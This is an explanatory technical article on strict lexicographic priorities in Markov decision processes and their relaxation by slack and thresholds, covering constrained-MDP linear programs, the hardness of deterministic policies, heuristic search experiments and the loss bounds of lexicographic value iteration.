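# Slack and threshold relaxations of lexicographic priorities in Markov decision processes

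## Strict priority orders in Markov decision processes and the reasons for relaxing them

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a task in which an agent makes a series of choices with partly random outcomes. Engineers use MDPs to plan routes, run buildings and steer robots, and most of these tasks have more than one objective. A lexicographic priority order is one way to handle several objectives. It ranks them by importance and compares options the way a dictionary orders words, using the second objective only when options tie exactly on the first, and the third only when they tie exactly on the first two.

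Slack and thresholds are two ways to relax a strict priority order. Slack lets the agent fall short of the best achievable result on a higher-priority objective, by up to a stated amount, to do better on a lower-priority one. A threshold makes the higher-priority objective count only up to a fixed target.

### States, values and policies

An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the process moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′) and yields a reward R(s, a, s′). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1.

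A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, and a deterministic one never randomizes. The value V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted total of rewards from state s onwards. Its Q value, Q(s, a), is the same total when the agent first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. For the best policy the two satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

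A planner that knows T and R can use value iteration, which starts from any guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. Q-learning, which doesn't need T, moves each estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards the reward just observed plus the discounted estimate for the next state. With either method, the agent ends up acting greedily, taking the action with the highest Q value in each state.

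In a multi-objective MDP, the reward is a vector with one component per objective, so each objective i has its own value functions Vᵢ and Qᵢ. The agent maximizes rewards, so a quantity to be minimized is written as a negative reward. For example, a 25-minute trip has a time value of −25.

### The strict order and the problem of ties

Under the strict lexicographic order, a value vector u ranks above a value vector v if they agree on every component before some position k and u is larger at position k, regardless of the later components. A multi-objective MDP with a priority order over its objectives is called a lexicographic MDP (LMDP), but authors define the term differently. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, use it for the strict order with no tolerance. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic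 Reward Preferences*, include slack in the definition.

Under a strict priority order, the second objective rarely affects the choice. If travel time comes first and accident risk second, a route of 30.00 minutes beats one of 30.01 minutes whatever the two risks are. Measured, real-valued travel times almost never tie exactly, so the agent in effect optimizes time alone. Learning makes this worse. Q-learning estimates values from random samples, so even two actions with identical true values end up with different estimates, such as −29.98 and −30.03, and sampling noise then determines which one the agent prefers. Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari made the general point in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998) that lower criteria are useful only if the main criterion has several optimal solutions.

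Ties between optimal policies are common when the first objective is a probability or takes only a few values. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) studies a robot that has to reach a target on a slippery grid without falling into holes. Where there are no holes nearby, wandering does not change the robot's chance of reaching the target, so many policies tie for the best chance. A standard verification tool returned a policy that took 345 steps on average, while another policy with the same chance of success took 34. Minimizing steps is clearly useful as a second objective here, and it takes effect without any tolerance on the first.

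Tic-tac-toe has the same structure, since the result is a win, a draw or a loss. Gabor and colleagues trained one learner on the result alone and another on the result first and the length of the game second. Against an opponent that moved at random, the second learner's wins took 3.28 steps on average and the first learner's 4.19. Part of the benefit came from exploration, because the extra criterion led the learner to try new moves. A single-criterion learner with explicit exploration did about as well. So the case for relaxing the order is strongest for objectives such as time, money or energy, which vary continuously and where small differences matter little.

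### What strict priority gives up, and what it keeps

The strict order also conflicts with continuity, a standard assumption about rational preference. In expected utility theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a ranking of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) satisfies four axioms if and only if it orders them by the expected value of a single number assigned to each outcome. The first three axioms require that any two lotteries are comparable, that the ranking is transitive, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion leaves their order unchanged (independence). The fourth, continuity, requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is as good as q.

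Strict priority violates the fourth. Let p be a 30-minute trip with no risk, q a 30-minute trip with a risk score of 5, and r a 31-minute trip with no risk. With time first, p beats q and q beats r. In a mixture of p and r, any chance of r, even one in a billion, pushes the expected time above 30 minutes and makes the mixture worse than q. If the chance of r is zero, the mixture is p, which is better than q. No mixture of p and r is therefore equally as good as q.

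A weighted sum of the two objectives cannot reproduce this. Suppose a designer counts each point of risk as λ minutes. For any positive λ, a small enough chance of the extra minute adds less to the sum than the 5λ added for q, so the weighted sum ranks the mixture above q, the reverse of the strict order. If λ is zero, p and q are tied. However, this argument concerns preferences over all possible lotteries. Shakerinava and colleagues note that when the environment is known and fixed, a designer may well find a single reward that is good enough for the task.

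Hausner showed in 1954 that if the continuity axiom is dropped and the other three are kept, lotteries still have expected utilities, but the utilities are vectors compared lexicographically. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* later gave a simpler derivation. The theorem does not fix the number of components in the vectors. Shakerinava and colleagues show that there are two when one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every lottery over safe outcomes. The first component then tracks the probability of staying safe, and the second tracks the utility otherwise obtained. They also extend Hausner's result to sequences of events by adding an axiom that past events do not affect preferences over what comes next, which yields an MDP with vector rewards.

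Their main result on behaviour is that very little of the usual theory depends on continuity. In a finite strict LMDP with discounting below 1 on every objective, there is always a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state at once (uniformly optimal). The proof is also a recipe:

1. Solve the MDP for the first objective alone.
2. In each state, delete every action that is not optimal for it. All policies in the smaller MDP that remains are equally good on the first objective.
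3. Solve the smaller MDP for the second objective, delete again, and go on down the list.

Constrained MDPs, which optimize one objective subject to bounds on the expected totals of the others, have no such guarantee. Their optimal policies may have to randomize, and the best stationary policy can depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to constrained MDPs violating the independence axiom as well as the continuity axiom.

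The discounting condition excludes some cases of interest. The theorem as stated does not cover the paper's own safety model, where the first component is an undiscounted probability. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues encountered this problem in practice on their grid. When the first objective is the undiscounted probability of reaching a target, every action left after the deletion can look optimal in its own state, but together these actions can keep the robot moving in circles so that it never reaches the target. Their method still deletes actions first, but then optimizes a modified second objective that rules out such loops.

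So strict priority is mathematically well behaved, but the objection is that it seldom describes what people want. Wray and colleagues call it "too rigid" because it rules out, for example, accepting a minimal risk for a large saving in cost. Shakerinava and colleagues, who defend the strict order as a formal object, concede that it suits only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that such objectives may be less common in practice.

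### Both relaxations on one example

Suppose a driver chooses among three routes and cares about time first and risk second. The motorway takes 25 minutes with a risk score of 5, the ring road 27 minutes with a score of 1, and the back road 40 minutes with a score of 0.

| Rule for time | Routes left for risk to decide between | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | motorway | motorway |
| Slack of 3 minutes | motorway, ring road | ring road |
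| Threshold of 30 minutes | motorway, ring road | ring road |
| Threshold of 45 minutes | all three | back road |
| Threshold of 20 minutes | motorway | motorway |

Strict priority selects the motorway because it is two minutes faster, regardless of its risk. A slack of 3 minutes keeps every route within 3 minutes of the fastest (up to 28 minutes), and the ring road is then chosen for its lower risk.

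A threshold τ caps each route's time value, replacing V₁ with min(V₁, τ). Travel times count as negative values, so a threshold of 30 minutes is τ = −30. The motorway's −25 and the ring road's −27 both become −30, an exact tie, while the back road stays at −40 and is eliminated. A threshold of 45 minutes caps all three values at −45, so the driver chooses on risk alone and takes the back road, which is 15 minutes slower than the motorway.

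In the last row, no route takes 20 minutes or less, so the cap changes nothing and the strict order applies. A designer who sets such an ambitious time target, perhaps intending only a modest tightening, removes risk from the decision.

Slack is measured from the best available result, whereas a threshold is a fixed value, so the two can lead to different choices when conditions change. If traffic adds 10 minutes to every route, the routes take 35, 37 and 50 minutes. A slack of 3 minutes still selects the ring road. The threshold of 30 minutes can no longer be met, so the driver goes back to the motorway. The threshold of 45 minutes, which was too loose before, now selects the ring road. However, slack does not take into account what travel time is acceptable. It allows a loss of up to 3 minutes even when the fastest route is already too slow, and no more than 3 when the driver has an hour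 to spare.

A weighted sum could also have produced the ring road. If each point of risk counts as λ minutes, the routes total 25 + 5λ, 27 + λ and 40 minutes, and the ring road has the lowest total for any λ between 0.5 and 13. With slack or a threshold, the designer specifies an amount of the higher objective, in minutes here, whereas a weight is an exchange rate between minutes and risk. Wray and colleagues argue that choosing such weights is often too onerous in practice. They also construct a four-state MDP in which no choice of weights singles out the lexicographic policy, though the example relies on reversing the priority order in half of the states.

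The permitted shortfall can apply to the whole policy's expected total from the start state (global slack, δ) or to each action, measured against the best action in the same state (local slack, η). The two are equivalent in the example because the driver chooses only once, but they differ over a long series of choices because small losses add up. Global slack turns the problem into a sequence of constrained MDPs, so it loses the strict order's guarantee of a deterministic, uniformly optimal policy.

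### How the two relaxations arose

Both grew out of ordinal dynamic programming, which dates from the 1970s. In *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (1974), Mitten proposed replacing the numerical objective with a preference relation, and gave conditions under which stage-by-stage optimization still finds the best sequence of decisions. He envisioned a computer presenting the alternatives at each stage and a person choosing the best one. Mitten's model had a finite horizon, and Sobel extended it to infinite horizons in 1975.

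Gabor and colleagues introduced thresholds to reinforcement learning in 1998. Their example is an ass standing between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the other, so it stays in the middle and starves. They cap the value of eating at the amount needed for survival, so that all policies that keep the animal alive tie on the first objective. The best of these policies is then the one that loses the fewest plates. They acknowledged that a capped value does not satisfy an exact Bellman-type recursion, and that the approximation they used instead can lose the optimal solution to the original problem.

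Mouaddib (2004), in *Multi-objective decision-theoretic path planning*, modelled path planning as an MDP with a multi-dimensional value function, for cases where utilities are hard to express as a single number. Later authors credit this work with introducing the strict lexicographic MDP. Wray and colleagues added slack in 2015. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, write that the purpose of slack is to ignore small differences in one objective in order to improve lower-priority ones. Their example is a hybrid car that uses a little more energy to switch its engine on and off less often.

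The 2015 paper's example is a different car, which can drive itself on main roads but not on side streets. Its planner minimizes travel time while the driver is alert and minimizes fatigue once the driver is tired. The planner allows a slack of 10 seconds on the expected time to the destination, so that it chooses roads suited to self-driving more often. This limit applies to the whole trip, but the paper's algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, deletes actions one state at a time, so it must convert the trip limit into a limit on each turn.

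## Slack as a limit on the total loss of a policy

The 10 seconds in the car example are a global slack, which the planner may use wherever on the trip it helps most. A planner can apply such a limit exactly, without converting it into limits on single turns, but this takes more computation than deleting actions state by state.

### The definition

Let Vᵢ(π) be the expected total of objective i when the agent starts in a fixed state s₀ and follows policy π. A problem with k objectives has k − 1 slacks, δ₁ to δₖ₋₁, each zero or larger. The last objective needs no slack because nothing ranks below it. The definition works down the list:

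- V₁* is the maximum of V₁(π) over all policies.
- V₂* is the maximum of V₂(π) over the policies with V₁(π) ≥ V₁* − δ₁.
- V₃* is the maximum of V₃(π) over the policies with V₁(π) ≥ V₁* − δ₁ and V₂(π) ≥ V₂* − δ₂.

The pattern continues to objective k. A policy is optimal if it attains Vₖ* while staying within all the limits above it.

Each slack after the first is therefore measured from the best value that the earlier slacks allow. Suppose the driver with three routes adds fuel as a third objective and must choose a single route. With a slack of 3 minutes on time, the lowest risk available is the ring road's 1, so a slack of 0.5 on risk allows a score of up to 1.5. If the driver measured the slack from the back road's 0 instead, the limit would be 0.5, and no route of 28 minutes or less would meet it.

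Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein used a lexicographic MDP with slack to reduce negative side effects, the harm an agent does because its model of the world leaves something out. The agent's task ranks first and a learned penalty for side effects ranks second, so the slack is the amount of task performance the agent may give up to avoid harm. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) extends the idea from a single list of objectives to a graph, with a tolerance on each link. In one example, a robot must reach a location, monitor one room and keep out of another, for customers who rank these jobs differently and accept different losses.

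### A series of constrained MDPs

Each line of the definition is a constrained MDP, since it maximizes one expected total subject to lower bounds on others. Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*, turned this into an algorithm, which Miura and colleagues call CM-Map:

1. Maximize V₁ with no constraints. Record V₁* and set the bound b₁ = V₁* − δ₁.
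2. Maximize V₂ subject to V₁ ≥ b₁. Record V₂* and set b₂ = V₂* − δ₂.
3. Go on down the list, adding one bound each time, and return the policy found for the last objective.

The planner uses only the values of the earlier solutions and can discard their policies. In an ordinary constrained MDP, the designer sets the bounds in advance, whereas here the planner computes them from the slacks.

Li and Sun (2017), in *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference*, describe the same series for zero slack. They object that every step unnecessarily starts again from the set of all policies. For tasks with a fixed number of time steps, they replace the series with a single backward pass through time that uses the strict order's rule for deleting non-optimal actions at each time step.

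This shortcut doesn't work for a positive global slack. With zero slack, an action that loses anything on the first objective is unacceptable regardless of the policy's other actions. If the slack is 3 minutes, a 3-minute detour is acceptable only if the rest of the trip loses no time, so the planner cannot judge the detour in isolation.

### The linear program

Each constrained MDP in the series still needs solving. Searching over policies directly is awkward, because a change of action in one state also changes how often the agent reaches the others. The usual method describes a policy by its occupation measure instead. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, and let Rᵢ(s, a) be the expected immediate reward for objective i. The value of the policy is then a simple sum:

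Vᵢ(π) = Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a)

With the x(s, a) as unknowns, step k of the series becomes a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

maximize Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) Rₖ(s, a)

subject to

- **Non-negativity:** x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action
- **Flow:** Σₐ x(s′, a) = 1[s′ = s₀] + γ Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) T(s, a, s′) for every state s′
- **Slack:** Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) ≥ Vᵢ* − δᵢ for every i < k

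The flow constraint requires the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it. The left side counts the times the agent acts in s′, and the right side counts its arrivals there. The term 1[s′ = s₀], which is 1 for the start state and 0 for every other state, counts the agent's start as an arrival. Without this constraint, the solver could assign more visits to a highly rewarding state than the agent could make.

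Miura and colleagues use a version for stochastic shortest path problems, which are tasks that end at a goal. These have no discounting, so γ is 1. The flow constraint applies to every state except the goals, and the total flow into the goals must equal 1.

To read a policy off the solution, the planner divides each x(s, a) by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′)

For example, if the solution has the agent take action a 2.0 times and action b 0.5 times on average in a state, the policy takes a there with probability 2.0/2.5 = 0.8 and b with probability 0.2. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that if the total for a state is zero, the policy never reaches that state, so any choice there will do.

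*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves that a policy obtained in this way has the right totals. Once the action probabilities in every state are fixed, the flow equations have exactly one solution. The numbers x satisfy these equations, so x gives the policy's true visit counts. The same argument shows that for any policy that remembers its whole history, there is a stationary policy with the same visit counts and therefore the same value on every objective, so the agent gains nothing from memory.

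The linear program also limits how much the policy has to randomize. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region. At a corner of this program, the number of positive x(s, a) is at most the number of visited states plus the number of slack constraints. Every visited state needs at least one action, which leaves at most k − 1 extra actions across the policy. With two objectives, the agent has to randomize in at most one state, between two actions.

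### Why the best policy may randomize

Miura and colleagues show the need for randomization with an example that has two routes from the start to the goal. The first route costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the second route costs 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second. The lowest possible cost on the first objective is 0, so a slack of δ₁ = 0.3 limits that cost to 0.3. Always taking the second route would exceed this limit, so the only deterministic policy within it always takes the first route, at a cost of 1 on the second objective.

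A randomized policy can use the slack. If the agent takes the second route with probability q, its expected costs are q on the first objective and 1 − q on the second. The limit allows q up to 0.3, so the best policy sets q to 0.3, which lowers the expected cost on the second objective to 0.7.

The gap widens as the slack grows. With a slack of 0.99, the randomized policy has a second cost of 0.01, while that of the deterministic policy is still 1. A deterministic policy can switch routes only at a slack of 1. More generally, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that restricting the agent to deterministic policies can lose as much as the difference between the best and worst policies.

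Similarly, the driver with a slack of 3 minutes has a limit of 28 minutes, and the ring road takes 27. If the driver takes the 40-minute back road on one trip in 13 and the ring road on the rest, the expected time is exactly 28 minutes and the expected risk falls from 1 to about 0.92.

No weighted sum of the objectives makes one of these mixtures the only optimal policy. In the two-route example, let the second cost count w times as much as the first. For w below 1, the agent always takes the first route, and for w above 1 it always takes the second and breaks the limit. At w = 1 the two routes tie, so every mixture is optimal for the weighted sum, including the one that always breaks the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* finds the same flaw in the general case. With the right weights, the best constrained policy is optimal for the weighted sum, but so are other policies,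 and a standard solver may return one of those.

The slack limits the expected total loss but not the loss on any single trip. In the two-route example, the agent loses 1 unit on 30% of trips and nothing on the others, so its expected loss is 0.3. If the agent instead reached some state on only 1% of trips, it could lose 30 units there each time and have the same expected loss. Capping the loss on every trip requires a different constraint.

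For this reason, the best policy also depends on how often the agent starts in each state. Suppose the agent reaches the fork on only half of its trips and starts at the goal on the rest. It can then take the second route with probability 0.6 whenever it reaches the fork, because the expected first cost is still 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If it reaches the fork on 30% of trips or fewer, it can take the second route every time. A policy computed for one mix of starting states may exceed the limit under another, or leave some slack unused.

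### Why the best deterministic policy is hard to find

Some designers will still want a deterministic policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* lists accountability, reproducibility and explainability as reasons. For example, a company might have to explain why a random draw determined what a customer saw. A carefully controlled random number generator can make the choices reproducible, but accountability and explainability remain problems. Miura and colleagues add that deterministic policies are useful when people need to interpret them.

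Finding the best deterministic policy is much harder than solving the linear program. Suppose a driver passes three junctions and can take a detour at each. The detours take 2, 2 and 3 minutes and remove 4, 4 and 7 points of risk, and the slack on time is 4 minutes. The 3-minute detour removes the most risk per minute, but it leaves only one minute, which is too little for either of the others. The best deterministic policy therefore takes the two short detours and removes 8 points. A randomized policy can take the 3-minute detour every time and one of the short ones half the time. On average, it uses all 4 minutes and removes 9 points.

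The deterministic version is the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. It is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The randomized version is easy because the driver can take a fraction of a detour. The driver ranks the detours by risk removed per minute and works down the list until the slack runs out. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) notes that the problem it studies includes many packing problems that generalize the knapsack problem.

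Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein proved that finding the best deterministic policy under global slack is NP-hard. They relied on a result for constrained MDPs from Feinberg's *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000). A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, and deciding whether a network has one is a classic hard problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a short version of the proof:

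1. Turn each of the N points into a state and each outgoing link into an action. Give the agent a reward of 1 every time it leaves s₀.
2. A deterministic policy either never returns to s₀, for a total of 1, or returns every m steps, for a total of 1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ).
3. A total of exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) means that the agent returns every N steps. It must then visit every other point once on the way, which is a Hamiltonian cycle.
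4. An upper and a lower bound on the total can force it to equal this number. A fast test of whether any deterministic policy meets both bounds would therefore be a fast test for Hamiltonian cycles.

A randomized policy can reach the target total even in a network with no Hamiltonian cycle. With four points and γ = 1/2, the target is 16/15. A policy that never returns to the start has a total of 1 and one that returns every three steps has a total of 8/7, so a mixture of the two can average 16/15.

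Approximation is one way around the difficulty. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* extends approximation methods for knapsack-like problems to MDPs, where the algorithm must track the agent's state as well as the budget it has used. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists deterministic policies under several expectation constraints among the open cases that motivated it. Global slack leads to this case whenever there are three or more objectives, because the last step then has at least two slack constraints.

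### Feasibility and reaching the goal

A fixed bound can be impossible to meet. If a designer requires an expected travel time of at most 20 minutes and the fastest route takes 25, the constrained MDP has no solution. A slack of any size, including zero, avoids this problem. The policy that maximizes V₁ has zero shortfall, so it satisfies the first limit and step 2 has at least one policy to choose from. The policy found in step 2 meets the first limit and has no shortfall on V₂, so it satisfies both limits in step 3. The same argument applies to each later step.

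In tasks that end at a goal, the agent also has to get there. Without discounting, a policy that wanders forever may have an infinite cost, or it may cost nothing if the wandering is free. Miura and colleagues call a policy proper if it reaches the goal from every state with probability 1. They prove that an optimal policy that is also proper exists under two conditions:

- At least one proper policy exists.
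- On the first objective, every improper policy has an infinite cost from the start state.

The proof adds one objective at a time. With only the first objective, the claim is a known result for ordinary shortest path problems. When the planner adds another, the previous policy still satisfies the constraints, so the new linear program has a solution. The slack constraint keeps the new policy's first cost at or below the finite value V₁* + δ₁, where V₁* now denotes the lowest first cost. An improper policy would have an infinite first cost, so the new policy must be proper.

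The second condition applies only to the first objective. Lower objectives can contain zero-cost loops, and in practice many do. For instance, a penalty for hitting an object is zero in most states. However, the condition excludes problems whose first objective allows zero-cost loops, such as the robot on the slippery grid. Its first objective was the probability of reaching the target, and moving in circles added no cost.

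Miura and colleagues see guaranteed feasibility as an advantage over constrained MDPs when the designer has no clear budget. This assumes the designer can state an acceptable loss more easily than an acceptable total. When a real budget exists, such as the charge in a battery, a fixed bound describes the problem better, and learning that no policy can meet the bound is useful.

### Planning time and heuristic search

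The linear program has a variable for every action in every state, so the planner has to list all the states, including those that no sensible policy would visit. Miura and colleagues avoid this with heuristic search, which generates states only as it needs them. They solve the constrained problems with I-dual, an algorithm that Trevizan and colleagues introduced in *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2016). It works as follows:

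1. Start from s₀ and generate the states that its actions can lead to.
2. Treat the states at the edge of the explored region as temporary goals. Charge the agent an estimate of the remaining cost, for each objective, when it arrives at one.
3. Solve the linear program for this small region.
4. Expand the edge states that the solution reaches, and repeat until it reaches only real goals.

The estimates must never exceed the true remaining costs. Unexplored routes then look at least as good as they are, so if the solver still leaves them out, exploring them could not improve the policy. The estimates also count towards the slack constraints, so the solver can reject a route that would break a limit even if its remaining costs were as low as estimated.

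Miura and colleagues added a way to reuse work between the steps of the series. The first step has no constraints, so they solve it with LAO* or LRTDP, established search algorithms for problems with a single cost. While the algorithm updates its estimates for the first cost, it also updates lower bounds on the other costs, which I-dual uses as its estimates in the later steps. The bounds remain valid because adding a constraint cannot reduce the lowest achievable cost. The method requires all costs to be non-negative. LAO* and LRTDP stop within a small error ε of the optimum, so the final policy may leave the last ε of the slack unused. In the experiments, the values matched those of the full linear program.

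They tested the planners on three kinds of problem, with a limit of 60 minutes of processor time and 2 GB of memory. In RaceTrack, a car's first objective is to reach the finish line in as few time steps as possible, its second is to change velocity as little as possible, and its third is to stay out of unsafe locations. The table shows the planning time and the number of states generated on three tracks, with a slack of 0.1 on each of the first two objectives.

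| Track | Full linear program | I-dual alone | LRTDP, then I-dual | LAO*, then I-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 361.8 s; 74,636 states | 22.6 s; 3,766 | 45.5 s; 2,096 | 26.4 s; 1,952 |
| sym | 57.9 s; 61,862 states | 378.7 s; 9,184 | 78.8 s; 3,354 | 45.2 s; 3,161 |
| track1 | 54.2 s; 14,270 states | 160.0 s; 8,268 | 65.7 s; 7,397 | 53.0 s; 7,039 |

On the blank track, the LAO* variant was almost 14 times as fast as the full linear program and generated under 3% of the states. On sym, I-dual alone generated about a seventh of the states but took more than six times as long as the full program. I-dual solves a new linear program after every expansion, and it needs many when the estimates are uninformative. Reusing the bounds from the first step helped a great deal on sym. Miura and colleagues write that both variants with reuse beat the full program on this track, but in their figures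 for this slack, only the LAO* variant did. The LRTDP variant was faster at the larger slacks they tried, 1 and 5.

Heuristic search gave no real benefit on track1 at slacks of 0.1 and 1. The track's layout meant that it had to generate about half of the states, and solving linear programs repeatedly offset any time it saved. At a slack of 5, however, the LAO* variant took 17.7 seconds, while the full program took 159.3 seconds. The full program became slower on all three tracks as the slack grew, but the search variants showed no such trend.

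The difference was largest in SearchRescue, where a vehicle must find a survivor on a grid and bring them to safety, with time as the first objective and fuel as the second. The presence of survivors at many locations is unknown at the start, and every combination of possibilities adds states. The 5 × 5 instances had about 89 million states on average in the settings where the count was available, and the full linear program solved none of them. The search variants solved between 17 and 28 of the 30 random instances in each setting, typically generating between 3,000 and 11,000 states on average. These averages cover only the instances that all three variants solved, so they leave out the hardest ones.

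The third problem was to plan a route for a hybrid car and decide when to run its engine, with travel time first, energy second and engine switches third. With slacks of 1 on time and energy, the full program took 195.4 seconds for the trip from Amherst to Northampton in Massachusetts, and the search variants took between 67.2 and 82.7 seconds. The variants generated fewer than a tenth of the states and differed little from one another. All of these timings are for exact planners. Miura and colleagues did not time lexicographic value iteration, which needs no linear program, so the results do not show how much extra time an exact solution takes.

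## Slack as a limit on the loss of each action

Lexicographic value iteration (LVI) limits the loss of each action instead of the total loss of the policy. Wray and colleagues based it on ordinary value iteration, so it needs no linear program. It returns a deterministic policy, but this may not be the best policy within a given global slack. Depending on the limit, the agent can lose far more than the designer intended or leave most of the permitted loss unused.

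### The algorithm

Every objective i except the last has a local slack ηᵢ. With one priority order for all states, LVI works as follows:

1. Run value iteration for objective 1 with every action available.
2. In each state, delete every action whose Q₁ value is more than η₁ below the best one.
3. Run value iteration for objective 2 with the remaining actions, then delete those more than η₂ below the best remaining one.
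4. Go on down the list. In each state, the final policy takes the remaining action with the highest value on the last objective.

If Aᵢ(s) is the set of actions still available in state s when the planner reaches objective i, the deletion rule is:

Aᵢ₊₁(s) = {a in Aᵢ(s) : maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ≤ ηᵢ}, with a′ ranging over Aᵢ(s)

The best action has no shortfall, so at least one action always remains. When every slack is zero, this is the procedure for the strict lexicographic order.

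*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines optimality with a global slack instead. LVI is much easier to compute because it compares only the actions in each state.

The weakness of LVI is that Q₁(s, a) measures the value of taking action a once and then acting optimally for objective 1. The final policy can instead take a slightly worse action at every step.

### How the losses add up

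Let V(s) be the highest achievable value of objective 1 from state s, and let W(s) be the value that the final policy achieves. The loss is L(s) = V(s) − W(s). If the policy takes action a in state s, that action survived the deletion, so:

V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + η

Q(s, a) and W(s) include the same immediate reward and differ only in what happens afterwards:

Q(s, a) − W(s) = γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) L(s′)

Combining the two gives:

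L(s) ≤ η + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) L(s′)

If M is the largest loss from any state, then M ≤ η + γM, so M ≤ η/(1 − γ). This bound equals the sum η + γη + γ²η + …, the total discounted loss of an agent that loses the full η at every step.

To keep the loss within δ, Wray and colleagues set η = (1 − γ)δ. For example, a total slack of 10 with γ = 0.9 gives a local slack of 1. The same derivation works for the lower objectives, but their loss is measured against the best value achievable with the actions left at that stage.

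Limiting the loss of each action limits the loss from every state, whereas a global slack limits it only from the start state. LVI's policy therefore doesn't depend on where the agent starts, and the agent cannot accept a large loss in a rarely visited state to gain on a lower-priority objective.

### An agent that never arrives

An agent can lose the full η/(1 − γ) in a simple problem. Suppose it is one step from a goal. Moving to the goal ends the task and gives a reward of 10 on the first objective and −1 on the second. Waiting gives a reward of 0 on both and leaves the agent where it is.

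With γ = 0.9, moving now yields 10 on the first objective, while waiting one step and then moving yields 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting loses 1, so LVI keeps it as an option if η = 1. On the second objective, an agent that waits forever incurs no penalty, so the final policy waits. Waiting leaves the agent in the same state, so it waits again at every step and never arrives. It loses all 10, which is exactly 1/(1 − 0.9).

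If η is even slightly below 1, LVI removes the option to wait, so the agent moves immediately and loses nothing on the first objective. No value of η produces a policy in between, but a global slack of 1 does, by allowing the agent to move with a probability of about 0.47 at each step. This lowers the first value from 10 to 9 and the expected discounted cost on the second objective from 1 to 0.9.

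Waiting loses less value further from the goal. Two steps away, the goal is worth only 9, so waiting loses 0.9. With η = 0.95, LVI forbids waiting next to the goal but allows it two steps away, and an agent that starts there never leaves.

The (1 − γ)δ rule prevents this only in states where the goal is worth more than δ. Waiting in a state with value v loses (1 − γ)v, which is within the limit whenever v is at most δ. For a slack of 1 and a reward of 10, this happens 23 or more steps from the goal, where discounting has reduced the goal's value to less than 1. An agent that starts there can stay put forever without breaking the limit. A global slack of 1 would also allow this, so a designer who needs the agent to reach the goal should not rely on a discounted total alone.

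An agent that replans often can wait forever even under a global slack. Suppose the agent next to the goal has a slack of 1 and plans to wait once and then move. After waiting, it plans again with a fresh slack of 1, measured from the 10 that is still available, and again chooses to wait once and then move. Every plan respects the limit, but the agent never moves because it replans after each wait.

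To avoid this, the agent has to carry its remaining slack forward. If an action loses ℓ, the average slack over the possible next states can be at most (δ − ℓ)/γ. In the example, waiting once uses all the slack, since (1 − 1)/0.9 = 0, so the agent has to move next.

### Large sacrifices that the limit forbids

The rule can also exclude actions that the global slack allows. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, it gives η = 0.01. Suppose the agent makes one choice and the task ends. Option A is worth 10 on the first objective and 0 on the second, while option B is worth 9 on the first and G on the second. A global slack of 1 allows option B, but LVI deletes it because its loss of 1 exceeds the local limit of 0.01. The agent therefore forgoes G, however large it is. Miura and colleagues attribute to Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein the general result that LVI's policy can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal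 one.

Medium-sized losses cause the same problem. The agent may lose 0.01 at every step forever, for a total of 1, but it may not lose 0.02 at each of the first 50 steps, even though the total would be only 0.79. The rule works best when the useful sacrifices are small and spread evenly over time, and it works poorly for choices such as which of two routes to take at the start of a trip.

For short tasks, the rule is stricter than necessary. If the agent always finishes within 20 steps, a local slack of 0.01 limits the total loss to about 0.18. A designer who knows the maximum number of steps H can instead set:

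η = δ / (1 + γ + … + γᴴ⁻¹)

For 20 steps, this raises η to about 0.055 without exceeding the total slack of 1. It still forbids option B, and it is safe only if every policy that LVI might return finishes in time. That condition fails in the waiting example.

Wray and colleagues describe the rule as a worst-case guarantee and note that users can relax it in practice. In tasks without discounting, users have to relax it to get any slack, because (1 − γ)δ is then zero and the strict order applies.

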